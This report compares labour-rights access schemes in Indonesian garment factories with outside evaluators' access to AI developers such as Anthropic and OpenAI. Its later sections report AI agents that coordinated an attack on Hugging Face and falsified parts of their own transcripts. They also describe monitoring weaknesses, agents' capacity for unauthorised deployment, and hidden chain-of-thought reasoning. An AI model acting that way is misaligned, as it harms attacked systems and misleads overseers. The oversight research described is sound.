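Getting suppliers to sign was not the main difficulty. By April 2014, 48 Adidas suppliers, 27 Nike suppliers and 15 suppliers of the other four brands had signed, though some may be counted under more than one brand. Adidas had 58 Indonesian suppliers in 2011, so most of them seem to have signed.

Factories complied best with the terms that were easiest to check. Rennie and colleagues interviewed more than 60 workers and factory-level representatives. They also cite an unpublished survey of 80 worker and business representatives at 24 suppliers, in which 84% said the union had an office and 70% said its representatives had received paid time off. But only 25% of the worker representatives believed they were guaranteed their old positions back when their union term ended.

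The Protocol helped a new union survive at Factory A, which made shoes only for Nike. Workers there formed an independent union in July 2012, alongside a legacy union that had helped the factory delay a rise in the minimum wage. The new union opposed the delay. In April and May 2013 attackers punched one organiser, gave another an electric shock and forced a third to take down the union's flag. The union said that most of the attackers were a local official and his associates, who had business ties to the factory.

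The organisers complained to the police, a state witness protection agency, the national human rights commission and Nike. They also raised the attacks at a meeting of the Protocol's national committee, in front of other brands. Nike acted quickly after Oxfam contacted its headquarters. The factory changed some of its staff, recognised the union and paid the full minimum wage. By July 2014 the union had an office, paid time off and its flag back, and it was still working without intimidation in 2016.

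The Protocol was only one source of pressure in this case, and Nike had unusual leverage because the factory's owner made shoes for no other company. Still, the organisers said the Protocol strengthened their resolve, and the attack on the flag suggests that their opponents took its terms seriously.

At Factory C, which supplied Adidas, managers used the Protocol against the union's members. In March 2014, a union leader who had been putting off an election held a meeting and claimed a new term. Only 37 of the 2,866 members attended. The next month, a meeting of more than 1,500 members elected a different team, but managers kept giving the first leader the Protocol's benefits and the members' dues. Adidas said it was not the right body to interpret a union's constitution, and the national committee, which can act only by consensus, treated the matter as an internal dispute. A visitor who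 asked to meet the union there would have met people whom most active members had rejected.

Arengo (2019), in *Future of Fashion*, a report for the International Labor Rights Forum, writes that no case had yet come to the national committee. The dispute at Factory C seems to contradict this, but the unions did settle most problems outside the formal procedure by contacting the brands directly. This worked for union leaders who knew whom to contact at Nike or Adidas, but a worker in a factory without a union would probably not have known.

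Pressure from even a determined brand could fail. New Balance cut its orders to one factory by 30% because the factory had missed compliance targets, but the union there noticed no improvement. At another factory, Adidas got a dismissed organiser reinstated, but the supplier then moved the Adidas orders to another part of its group. Adidas accepted that this was a business decision, while the union believed the supplier was trying to escape the Protocol.

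The Protocol also covers only the brands' direct suppliers. *Putting Workers' Agency at the Centre in the Indonesian Sportswear Industry* (Siegmann, Merk and Knorringa, 2014) reports that unions tried to extend it to the second tier, but the brands resisted. This probably leaves out many of the workers who need it most, since Fair Wear's *Indonesia Country Study* (2018) describes conditions in small and medium-sized garment firms as generally much worse than in the large suppliers that outsiders scrutinise. By 2021 the national committee had stopped functioning, and Fair Wear said the Protocol was in an "existential crisis".

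### Did factories without a union gain anything?

The notes to the Protocol acknowledge that many supplier factories had no union, but say that its terms still bind suppliers there and that the brands must monitor compliance. In practice, this returns monitoring to the brands' auditors, who rarely find violations of freedom of association.

All four factories that Rennie and colleagues studied had unions, so their research cannot show whether factories without unions benefited. The best evidence that some did comes from a Fair Wear interview with a leader of Garteks, one of the five unions. The leader said that contact with brands through the Protocol and corporate responsibility programmes had helped Garteks gain recognition in some newly opened factories in Central Java. This is one official's account, and it does not separate the Protocol's effect from that of the other programmes. A better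 test would check whether suppliers that had no union in 2011 gained one more often than similar factories outside the Protocol.

### Framework agreements where unions are weak or restricted

Inditex's dealings with the global union federation allow a rough comparison between countries. The Tangier factories had no known union to hold managers to their promises after the visiting delegation left, and the line managers who served as staff delegates were unlikely to try.

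The River Rich dispute in Cambodia was settled a few months before Inditex signed its agreement. It ended much better, partly because a union was there to strike when the first deal failed. The union was small and new, but that was evidently enough to make outside pressure useful, at least in a country where independent unions could operate.

Siegmann and colleagues noted in 2014 that the law restricted independent unions in both China and Vietnam, which along with Indonesia are the main producers of athletic sportswear. Chinese unions needed the approval of the state-controlled All-China Federation of Trade Unions, and Vietnamese factory unions had to belong to a single national confederation. Under such rules, a copy of the Indonesian Protocol would give the official union the office, the paid time and the right to invite visitors.

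Restricted unions are also less likely to take part in cross-border checks. In January 2026, union representatives from Adidas's supplier countries met in Indonesia to discuss how the company applies its labour standards. IndustriALL lists representatives from Cambodia, Indonesia, Pakistan, India and Myanmar, but none from China or Vietnam.

Outsiders can still uncover violations in countries where independent unions are weak, as they did at Hansae Vietnam, but getting those violations corrected is harder. Hansae stopped making corrections when Nike left, and workers had no independent union to press for them in Nike's place.

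### What can stand in for a union?

Outside monitors, hotlines, worker committees and community groups can each do part of a union's job. They differ in what they are likely to find and in who can get rid of them.

| Substitute | Who can dismiss it | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Outside monitor | Its funders, and the factory if taking part is voluntary | Hazards and false records, and abuse if it interviews workers privately |
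| Hotline | Whoever runs it, which may be the company | Problems that workers recognise and dare to report |
| Elected worker committee | The employer, in practice, by choosing its members or not holding meetings | Everyday problems, if workers really choose the members |
| Community group | Its donors, but not the employer | Abuse that workers will discuss only away from work |

Outside monitors have technical skills that the others usually lack. Better Work, the inspection programme that assessed Hansae, had 216 member factories in Indonesia in January 2021, with about 386,000 workers. Under a protocol with the labour ministry, the programme treats obstructing a union as a zero-tolerance violation (Better Work Indonesia, 2018). But Indonesian factories can choose whether to join, whereas Cambodia requires every exporting garment factory to take part. Some labour advocates attribute the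 programme's limited effect on union rights to the lack of leverage that comes with voluntary membership.

A company can also ignore a monitor that it cannot dismiss. In 2004 Adidas agreed to let the Worker Rights Consortium (WRC) investigate Factory C, accepted its findings and persuaded the factory to reinstate several dismissed union members. The next year the factory dismissed 33 workers, including the union's entire leadership. The WRC found the dismissals unlawful, but Adidas no longer treated the WRC's findings as authoritative. Adidas did not accept that the factory had broken its code until Indonesia's human rights commission reached the same conclusion, and it never got the leaders reinstated.

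How well a hotline works depends heavily on what happens after a worker calls. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Model agreement for freedom of association and collective bargaining protection and grievances* calls for independent investigation, commercial consequences for suppliers that refuse to fix problems, and public reporting of the outcome. The Fair Food Program's hotline, which serves a largely non-union workforce, is backed by independent investigation and commercial consequences, and the program publishes overall results. An employer-run hotline may have none of these features, and workers have good reason to wonder who will hear recordings of their calls.

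Of the substitutes for an independent union, worker committees are the easiest for management to control. Indonesian law requires one in every company with more than 50 workers, but Better Work found that 45% of its member factories had no functioning committee. In many of the others, managers had chosen the workers' representatives. Union officials told Fair Wear that some employers cited the committee as a reason workers did not need a union. A committee that management controls can be worse than none, because visitors who talk to its members may believe that the workforce is represented. OpenAI's list of approved contacts for Apollo Research poses a similar but smaller risk, although Apollo can ask to speak with others.

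Community groups can meet workers at home, where no manager is listening, but they usually have no right to see a payroll or negotiate a remedy. In Indonesia, few labour groups are active, and those that are mostly train unions and give them legal help. The union that Standow and colleagues studied in Dindigul had roots in the villages, and its contract also gave it bargaining power and the right to enter the workplace.

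These substitutes can still be useful where workers have a real union. Clean Clothes Campaign has argued that workers with true representation do not always need an outside body, because they can raise problems on the spot. That is plausible for unpaid overtime, but less so for harassment. Canning (2025) reports in *Indonesia* that four unions, including SPSI and the independent KASBI, represent workers at the two Central Java factories where the WRC found a pattern of harassment.

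### Does access need organisation, or help to build it?

Better Work's record in Indonesia gives some support to the view that access works only where workers have already organised. A 2016 study by Amengual and Chirot, as summarised by Fair Wear, found that the programme strengthened state enforcement where unions had mobilised to pressure local officials, particularly over minimum wages. Global Deal's *Improving conditions in the export garment sector in Indonesia* also describes workers' organisations as critical to amplifying the programme's impact.

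The Fair Food Program complicates this view because it reached farms where most workers had no union. But the Coalition of Immokalee Workers had already organised farmworkers outside the workplace. The view is therefore more convincing if "organisation" includes independent bodies outside the workplace as well as unions inside it.

The best evidence for the opposite view, that access helps workers to organise, comes from Honduras. The WRC found that Fruit of the Loom, the parent company of Russell Athletic, had closed a factory there to keep out a union. Under pressure from 132 universities, some of which ended their contracts, the company agreed in 2009 to reopen the factory, rehire the workers and recognise the union. It also held training sessions for workers at all its Honduran factories, at which union officials and company representatives jointly promised that nobody would suffer for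 joining a union. Labour activists who took part told Arengo that this greatly emboldened workers.

A decade later, five of the company's Honduran factories had unions, and the number of unionised clothing factories in the country had risen from two to 18. The agreement was only partly responsible. Fruit of the Loom owned its factories, so it could give their managers orders, and Honduras had recently raised the fine for unjustly dismissing a union member a hundredfold. Workers had also begun to organise before anyone gave them access, which was why the company closed the factory.

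Outside support may also weaken workers' own organising. Lupo and Bartley (2024), in *Do promises of support from distant buyers bolster or undermine local demands*, conclude from research in Indonesia that buyers' initiatives could hinder grassroots mobilisation in some circumstances. One possible reason is that workers see less need to risk organising if they expect a foreign brand to solve the problem.

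Access seems better at protecting and enlarging a small group of organisers than at creating one, but its terms matter. The Indonesian Protocol admits outside officials only where a union can invite them. In Honduras, Fruit of the Loom let union officials address the whole workforce, including at factories that had no union, so the Honduran terms are the better model for a workplace where nobody has organised yet.

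## What access have AI developers given outside evaluators?

The outsiders given access to AI developers are mostly evaluators. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It has published many of the terms of its engagements, which provide a good record of how access has changed.

### From informal tests to a staff interview

METR started as ARC Evals, part of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and was renamed METR in December 2023. By then its staff had tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. These tests were informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, and METR publicly corrected some people's belief that they were audits. METR had no right to tell outsiders what it had found, and nobody formally expected the results to influence a release. The access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. With GPT-4,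 the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further, which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss), and they never had access to the version that OpenAI released.

The terms of access were much better by 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave a small METR team both its full internal report and the version it planned to publish, and asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR thought the redactions were justified on balance.

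METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, for example that no training had aimed to quietly reduce a capability relevant to the assessment. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers, then asked to interview employees who had not yet read them, to see whether their accounts matched. Anthropic posted an open call on Slack for volunteers who knew the subject. METR could contact them and other employees privately and meet them one to one.

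This comes close to the private interviews that labour investigators hold, but METR had held only one by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that employee's account and Anthropic's answers, but one interview provides little reassurance. If one employee in ten knew about a problem and half of those would mention it, a single interview would have a 5% chance of uncovering it. Choosing people with relevant knowledge improves the odds, but those who answer a company's call for volunteers may be happier with the company than their colleagues are.

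METR achieved more by sending Anthropic written questions. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to leave out incriminating reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic seems not to have checked carefully enough until METR asked, though there is no sign that anyone lied.

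On other points, METR had to rely on what Anthropic told it. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power used in training had grown between models. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the risk report. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage, but that would also be true if employees had been too afraid to report it.

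Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication, as their non-disclosure agreement required, and changed nothing. METR informally understood that the company would check for leaks and not alter the conclusions.

### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and see the model's raw chain of thought, and supplied confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which confidential details METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which no company had a right to approve. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed approval to publish.

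Any company could withdraw before approving its details for publication, and METR would not tell the public. The companies that stayed may therefore look better than a typical developer, although there is no evidence that any withdrew. Companies could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.

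METR says it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though customers or regulators might have found those the most useful part.

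### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how access terms can change findings, because the investigators described the access they had at each stage. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research examine seven questions. These included which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI requested the seventh question, which was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

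Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how good its own investigation was, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. Even a flawless report with this scope could have shown little about whether OpenAI had kept its safety commitments.

The scope also fell short of what METR had asked for. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in an incident and analyse their training data. The investigation at OpenAI did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, and the investigators could not run the main model involved. OpenAI had shut that model down and said its own researchers could not use it either.

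The planned two days became six over three visits:

| Visit | Records that OpenAI supplied | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts of agents' work, then about 200 more; the full set of messages between agents came late on the last day | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same records, with more time and answers about how OpenAI had selected them | Much better understanding, but most of the relevant activity was missing |
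| 15–16 August | Almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had | Nearly complete |

The investigators estimated how many transcripts were missing with a check that other outside evaluators could use. The agents had left transcripts of their actions and messages on a shared board, and a complete set of transcripts would include the sender of every message. The investigators drew 100 messages at random, found that 15 were about the attack on Hugging Face, and looked for the senders of those 15 in the transcripts. They found only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the investigators had roughly 30% of the relevant activity. After more transcripts were supplied in mid-August, agents in the dataset accounted for well over 95% of message-board activity.

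A factory inspector does something similar when comparing pay slips with clock-in times. The check works only if the outsider can get two records of the same events and the company has not altered them to match.

The extra transcripts changed the findings considerably. The investigators learned only on the mid-August visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, in about 7% of those reviewed. They also learned that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was the name of an agent and not a stage of some project, as they had thought. A later agent with a similar name had coordinated hundreds of others. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back, but the investigators had no right to the extra four days.

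Over the three visits they spoke in some depth with nine researchers and found them forthcoming. They asked mainly about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had assembled the datasets. Because the conversations were technical and the researchers were looking into the incident themselves, they are little evidence of what OpenAI's staff would tell an outsider about their managers.

The investigators analysed most of the material with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using about $400,000 in free credits. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the incident. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they noticed it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out deliberate deception. An evaluator with more time, or with permission to use another company's model on the transcripts, would have less of this problem.

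OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public report to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and technical details. METR and OpenAI agreed on wording to describe what was missing, and METR stated at the top of the public report that no other redaction was important to its conclusions.

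Drafts passed between METR and OpenAI for more than three weeks before publication on 26 August. METR changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. It acknowledged that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in had affected its judgement during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its findings.

### A stricter pilot in the same building

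While that investigation was under way, OpenAI tried a different arrangement, which CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* described in October. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each had one researcher test OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

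OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. This exercise and a similar one at Anthropic in March found several weaknesses in the companies' monitoring systems. METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

The outside evaluators had deep access, but the publication terms were worse than those for the four-company report a few months earlier. Readers of the summary cannot tell whether it leaves out something important.

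### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the companies' private negotiations with evaluators told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

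Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The evaluators in its summer pilot had not been free to disclose this.

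The companies reasonably fear that evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals. METR (2026) sorts the information it holds into six levels of confidentiality and limits who can see the most sensitive material. However, METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

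One of the two precautions the negotiators discussed was to have the developer's employees observe embedded evaluators at work, much as OpenAI's pilot had provided an escort. An observer might prevent a leak, but an engineer is unlikely to criticise a manager while a colleague is listening, just as garment workers were unlikely to do so with a supervisor nearby. A developer could reduce this problem by having the observer sit in on work with code and documents but not on interviews.

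The other precaution was to bar an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If this applied to whole organisations, no single organisation could repeat the four-company report with embedded staff. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither company seems to have insisted on such a broad ban.

Neither precaution would settle what to do when a fact is both a trade secret and evidence of risk. In the 2025 sabotage review, Anthropic withheld from the public its estimates of how much its training had scaled up. METR relied on those estimates to judge the models' capabilities but agreed that publishing them would probably help competitors. Readers have to trust METR on that point, which is easier if METR is free to object to redactions.

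In a public letter in September, evaluators called for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

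### What Anthropic agreed to

The next day Anthropic announced the most generous terms any developer has made public. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the models). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly challenge them without revealing what was redacted.

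Anthropic, which compared the arrangement to the resident examiners in large banks, is building a system with three tiers:

- **Narrow review.** Evaluators investigate a limited subject and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is at this level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August 2026 Risk Report.
- **Wider review.** Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
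- **Employee-like access.** Evaluators have similar publication rights and work inside the company. METR is the only one so far.

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and was in talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic described these partnerships as early, with more limited access and publication rights.

Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, more access and freedom to publish after the current review. That is a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic during the review. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by setting the criteria for promotion in advance and basing them on how well the evaluator protects secrets.

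### What the other developers allow

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 cover narrower assignments. Apollo has a team of six inside the company for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will examine monitoring and alignment (whether models act as their developers intend), focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, while Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

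These agreements give evaluators less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September, when he pledged to match Anthropic's plan for employee-level access. Zvi welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators but thinks they fall well short of that pledge. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI employee who was the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, also thinks they fall well short. He wrote that the programme treats auditors as contractors hired for specific tasks, according to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which draws on NPR's reporting. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

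Much less is known about Google, Meta and xAI. Google and Meta shared internal models and confidential information for the four-company report, but neither appears to have announced embedded evaluators. xAI has signed the White House accord, which includes a pledge of independent evaluation, but METR does not list xAI among its past partners, and the company does not seem to have published terms for outside access.

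Publication terms have improved since 2025, though not steadily:

| Engagement | Developer's control over the text | What evaluators could disclose about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company report, May 2026 | No approval, but each company could redact its own information or leave silently | METR noted those it thought highly relevant |
| OpenAI monitoring pilot, summer 2026 | Broad summary only, which OpenAI could redact | Nothing independently |
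| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the scope and terms | Descriptions in wording agreed with OpenAI |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Redactions in narrow categories | METR can challenge them in public |
| Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 | Redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

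No developer appears to have publicly accepted all of METR's October proposals. Anthropic comes closest, since METR can publish without approval and describe the limits on its access. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. That should make conversations easier, but encouragement is weaker than a promise that employees can speak to METR without the company identifying them. OpenAI's list of approved contacts is further from the proposal.

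### What has the access produced?

Access has led to public criticism of a developer's own safety case. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks from automating AI research and concluded that the company had not adequately supported it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR had also found in earlier research that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind. Even candid staff can therefore give unreliable answers to some questions, much as workers at Hansae were wrong about their factory's profits.

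METR's October 2026 review reveals more about the value of confidential material. It examined the section of Anthropic's August Risk Report headed "Misalignment in high-stakes settings", which argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

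The four-company report gave the public a judgement about internal models that outsiders could not test for themselves. METR concluded that in February and March 2026, agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against security measures and monitoring. METR expected them to become considerably more robust in the following months.

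On 20 October METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic had announced METR's employee-level access only five days before, so the review probably relied more on earlier arrangements than on that access. METR has since published its own assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026, having previously criticised the company's evidence on the subject.

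Most of this work tests whether a company's argument is sound. It reveals less about whether staff follow the procedures that the argument depends on. The reviews also appear months after the reports they assess. METR published its criticism of the February Risk Report in May, and its reviews of two sections of the August report in October and November. Developers release new models within such intervals, so a warning may come after the company has released a stronger one.

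### Chosen evaluators and small teams

Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who evaluates them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. METR's disclosures support her claim, since it admits that wanting to preserve relationships affected both the four-company report and the Hugging Face investigation.

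METR relies on donations, and donors committed around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It therefore depends on AI developers for access but not for fees.

Some evidence suggests that an evaluator can criticize a developer without ending the relationship. Anthropic gave METR employee-level access five months after METR publicly found one of Anthropic's risk arguments inadequate. But this is a single case, and a company that wants credit for openness has good reason to pick a well-known critic over an obscure one. It also does not show how Anthropic would respond to a finding that delayed a valuable release.

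Assigning auditors at random, which worked in Gujarat, would prevent developers from choosing their own evaluators, but it requires a pool of qualified auditors, and few organisations have METR's experience. A developer could also reasonably object to sharing its most sensitive information with an evaluator chosen at random. It would be more practical for someone other than the developer to approve a list of evaluators and assign them to developers.

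The size of the teams is another limitation. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners and have decades of experience with them. In the same article, however, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

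Krell is right if an audit means checking everything. Anthropic's August Risk Report is 186 pages long, and each claim may rest on many more pages of test results and messages. But six full-time evaluators are a large increase on earlier access. The Hugging Face investigators had about 18 person-days on site, which six people would match in three days. Evaluators can also divide the work, as SecureBio and METR have done with different chapters of the August report.

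A small team with broad access can catch many problems if it chooses what to examine and the company cannot predict its choices, just as re-checking a fifth of the readings helped keep auditors honest in Gujarat. It is less likely to find a problem that only a few people know about, such as a safety test that one team cut short. To find such a problem, the six evaluators would need an employee to tell them where to look.

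## Can AI developers' staff speak freely to outsiders?

Employees are unlikely to tell evaluators where to look if they think they could be fired for it. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom say the company objected to their contact with outside safety groups. OpenAI says all three had mishandled sensitive information.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked on safety and alignment. All three co-wrote a 2025 paper, led by Balesni and Korbak, arguing that developers should keep models' chain of thought readable so that people can monitor it. Korbak was also OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in.

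The fullest account of the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal investigation, reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni and others wrote a similar proposal inside OpenAI, and Balesni discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it and that he removed company secrets before sharing the text.

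Greenblatt was also the Redwood researcher on the Hugging Face investigation, so Korbak had work reasons to be in touch with him. They communicated on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI was investigating a leak, and its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete automatically.

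A week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them. Koch (2026) points out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that two days before the dismissals, OpenAI had signed the White House accord, which included a pledge of independent evaluation. Koch runs a group that supports AI whistleblowers.

### What each side says

OpenAI says an internal investigation found the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. Its 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, describes a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had made public. OpenAI denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI also said the three had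 violated policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and say the company never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but not which messages it meant. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations.

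Wang says the stated reason in her case was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had once needed the inbox for work, had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

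Some of the evidence supports OpenAI. The investigation followed an apparent leak to the press, and the company had tolerated much public criticism from these researchers. Korbak had even posted that he was "very happy that I'm allowed to say" how unhappy he was with much of what OpenAI did. But OpenAI has not described the mishandled information even in general terms, and its public explanation does not fit well with the reasons the researchers say they heard. Zvi found that most outside commentators believed the researchers, though he accepts that OpenAI may have legal or ethical reasons for saying so little.

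Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and METR has since hired him. Outsiders still do not know who the source was, whether any of the three broke a rule they could have known about, or what happened to the other employees the security team questioned.

Even if the leak inquiry was sincere, it could have done damage. Investigators looking for a leak naturally start with the staff who talk to outsiders most, and evaluators depend on those staff.

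### What happened afterwards

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its own researchers and outside researchers. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations.

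OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, sets out protocols for its new evaluators, including a section on discussions with employees. These protocols partly meet the request for clear rules, but they are restrictive. Sydney Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. One of them, Transluce, can speak only with researchers OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Mother Jones.

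All three former employees see the November terms as a retreat from Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. In a statement that Zvi reproduces, Balesni recalls that evaluators were already haggling over small improvements in access during his last week. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the dismissals.

### How uncertainty affects interviews

Whichever side is right, an employee may hesitate to answer an evaluator's question because three colleagues lost their jobs after dealing with outsiders and nobody has explained exactly what they did wrong. If the three did break a clear rule, OpenAI has not said which one, so other staff cannot learn what to avoid.

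In the earlier illustrative model, 20 interviews had a 64% chance of detecting a violation if half of those who knew about it would talk. If the dismissals halved that share, the chance would fall to about 40%. Korbak says former colleagues have told the three that they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, but this account is second-hand and comes from one side of the dispute.

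Evaluators could help measure how freely staff can speak to outsiders by publishing how many employees declined to talk to them. Apollo Research seems well placed to do this because, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it has secured the right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work publicly.

Clear rules would help honest staff most. Anthropic tells employees to share information with METR unless it falls into a listed category, such as model architectures, so an engineer there can check the list before answering. At OpenAI, an engineer who is not on Apollo's list of approved contacts cannot say much without the company's involvement.

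Even Anthropic's rule would not have resolved the dispute over opaque designs. Balesni and Korbak were worried about the architecture of future models, which is among the most valuable secrets an AI company has. Anthropic staff with the same worry could tell METR about it, but perhaps not in enough detail for METR to judge whether they were right. One possible solution is to let a single cleared evaluator hear such details under strict confidentiality and publish only a conclusion.

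### Contracts, shares and speaking policies

AI companies have good reason to bind their staff with confidentiality agreements, as they do, because an employee who takes a training method to a rival can destroy an advantage that cost billions of dollars. But an agreement broad enough to protect every secret can also cover evidence that a company broke a safety commitment.

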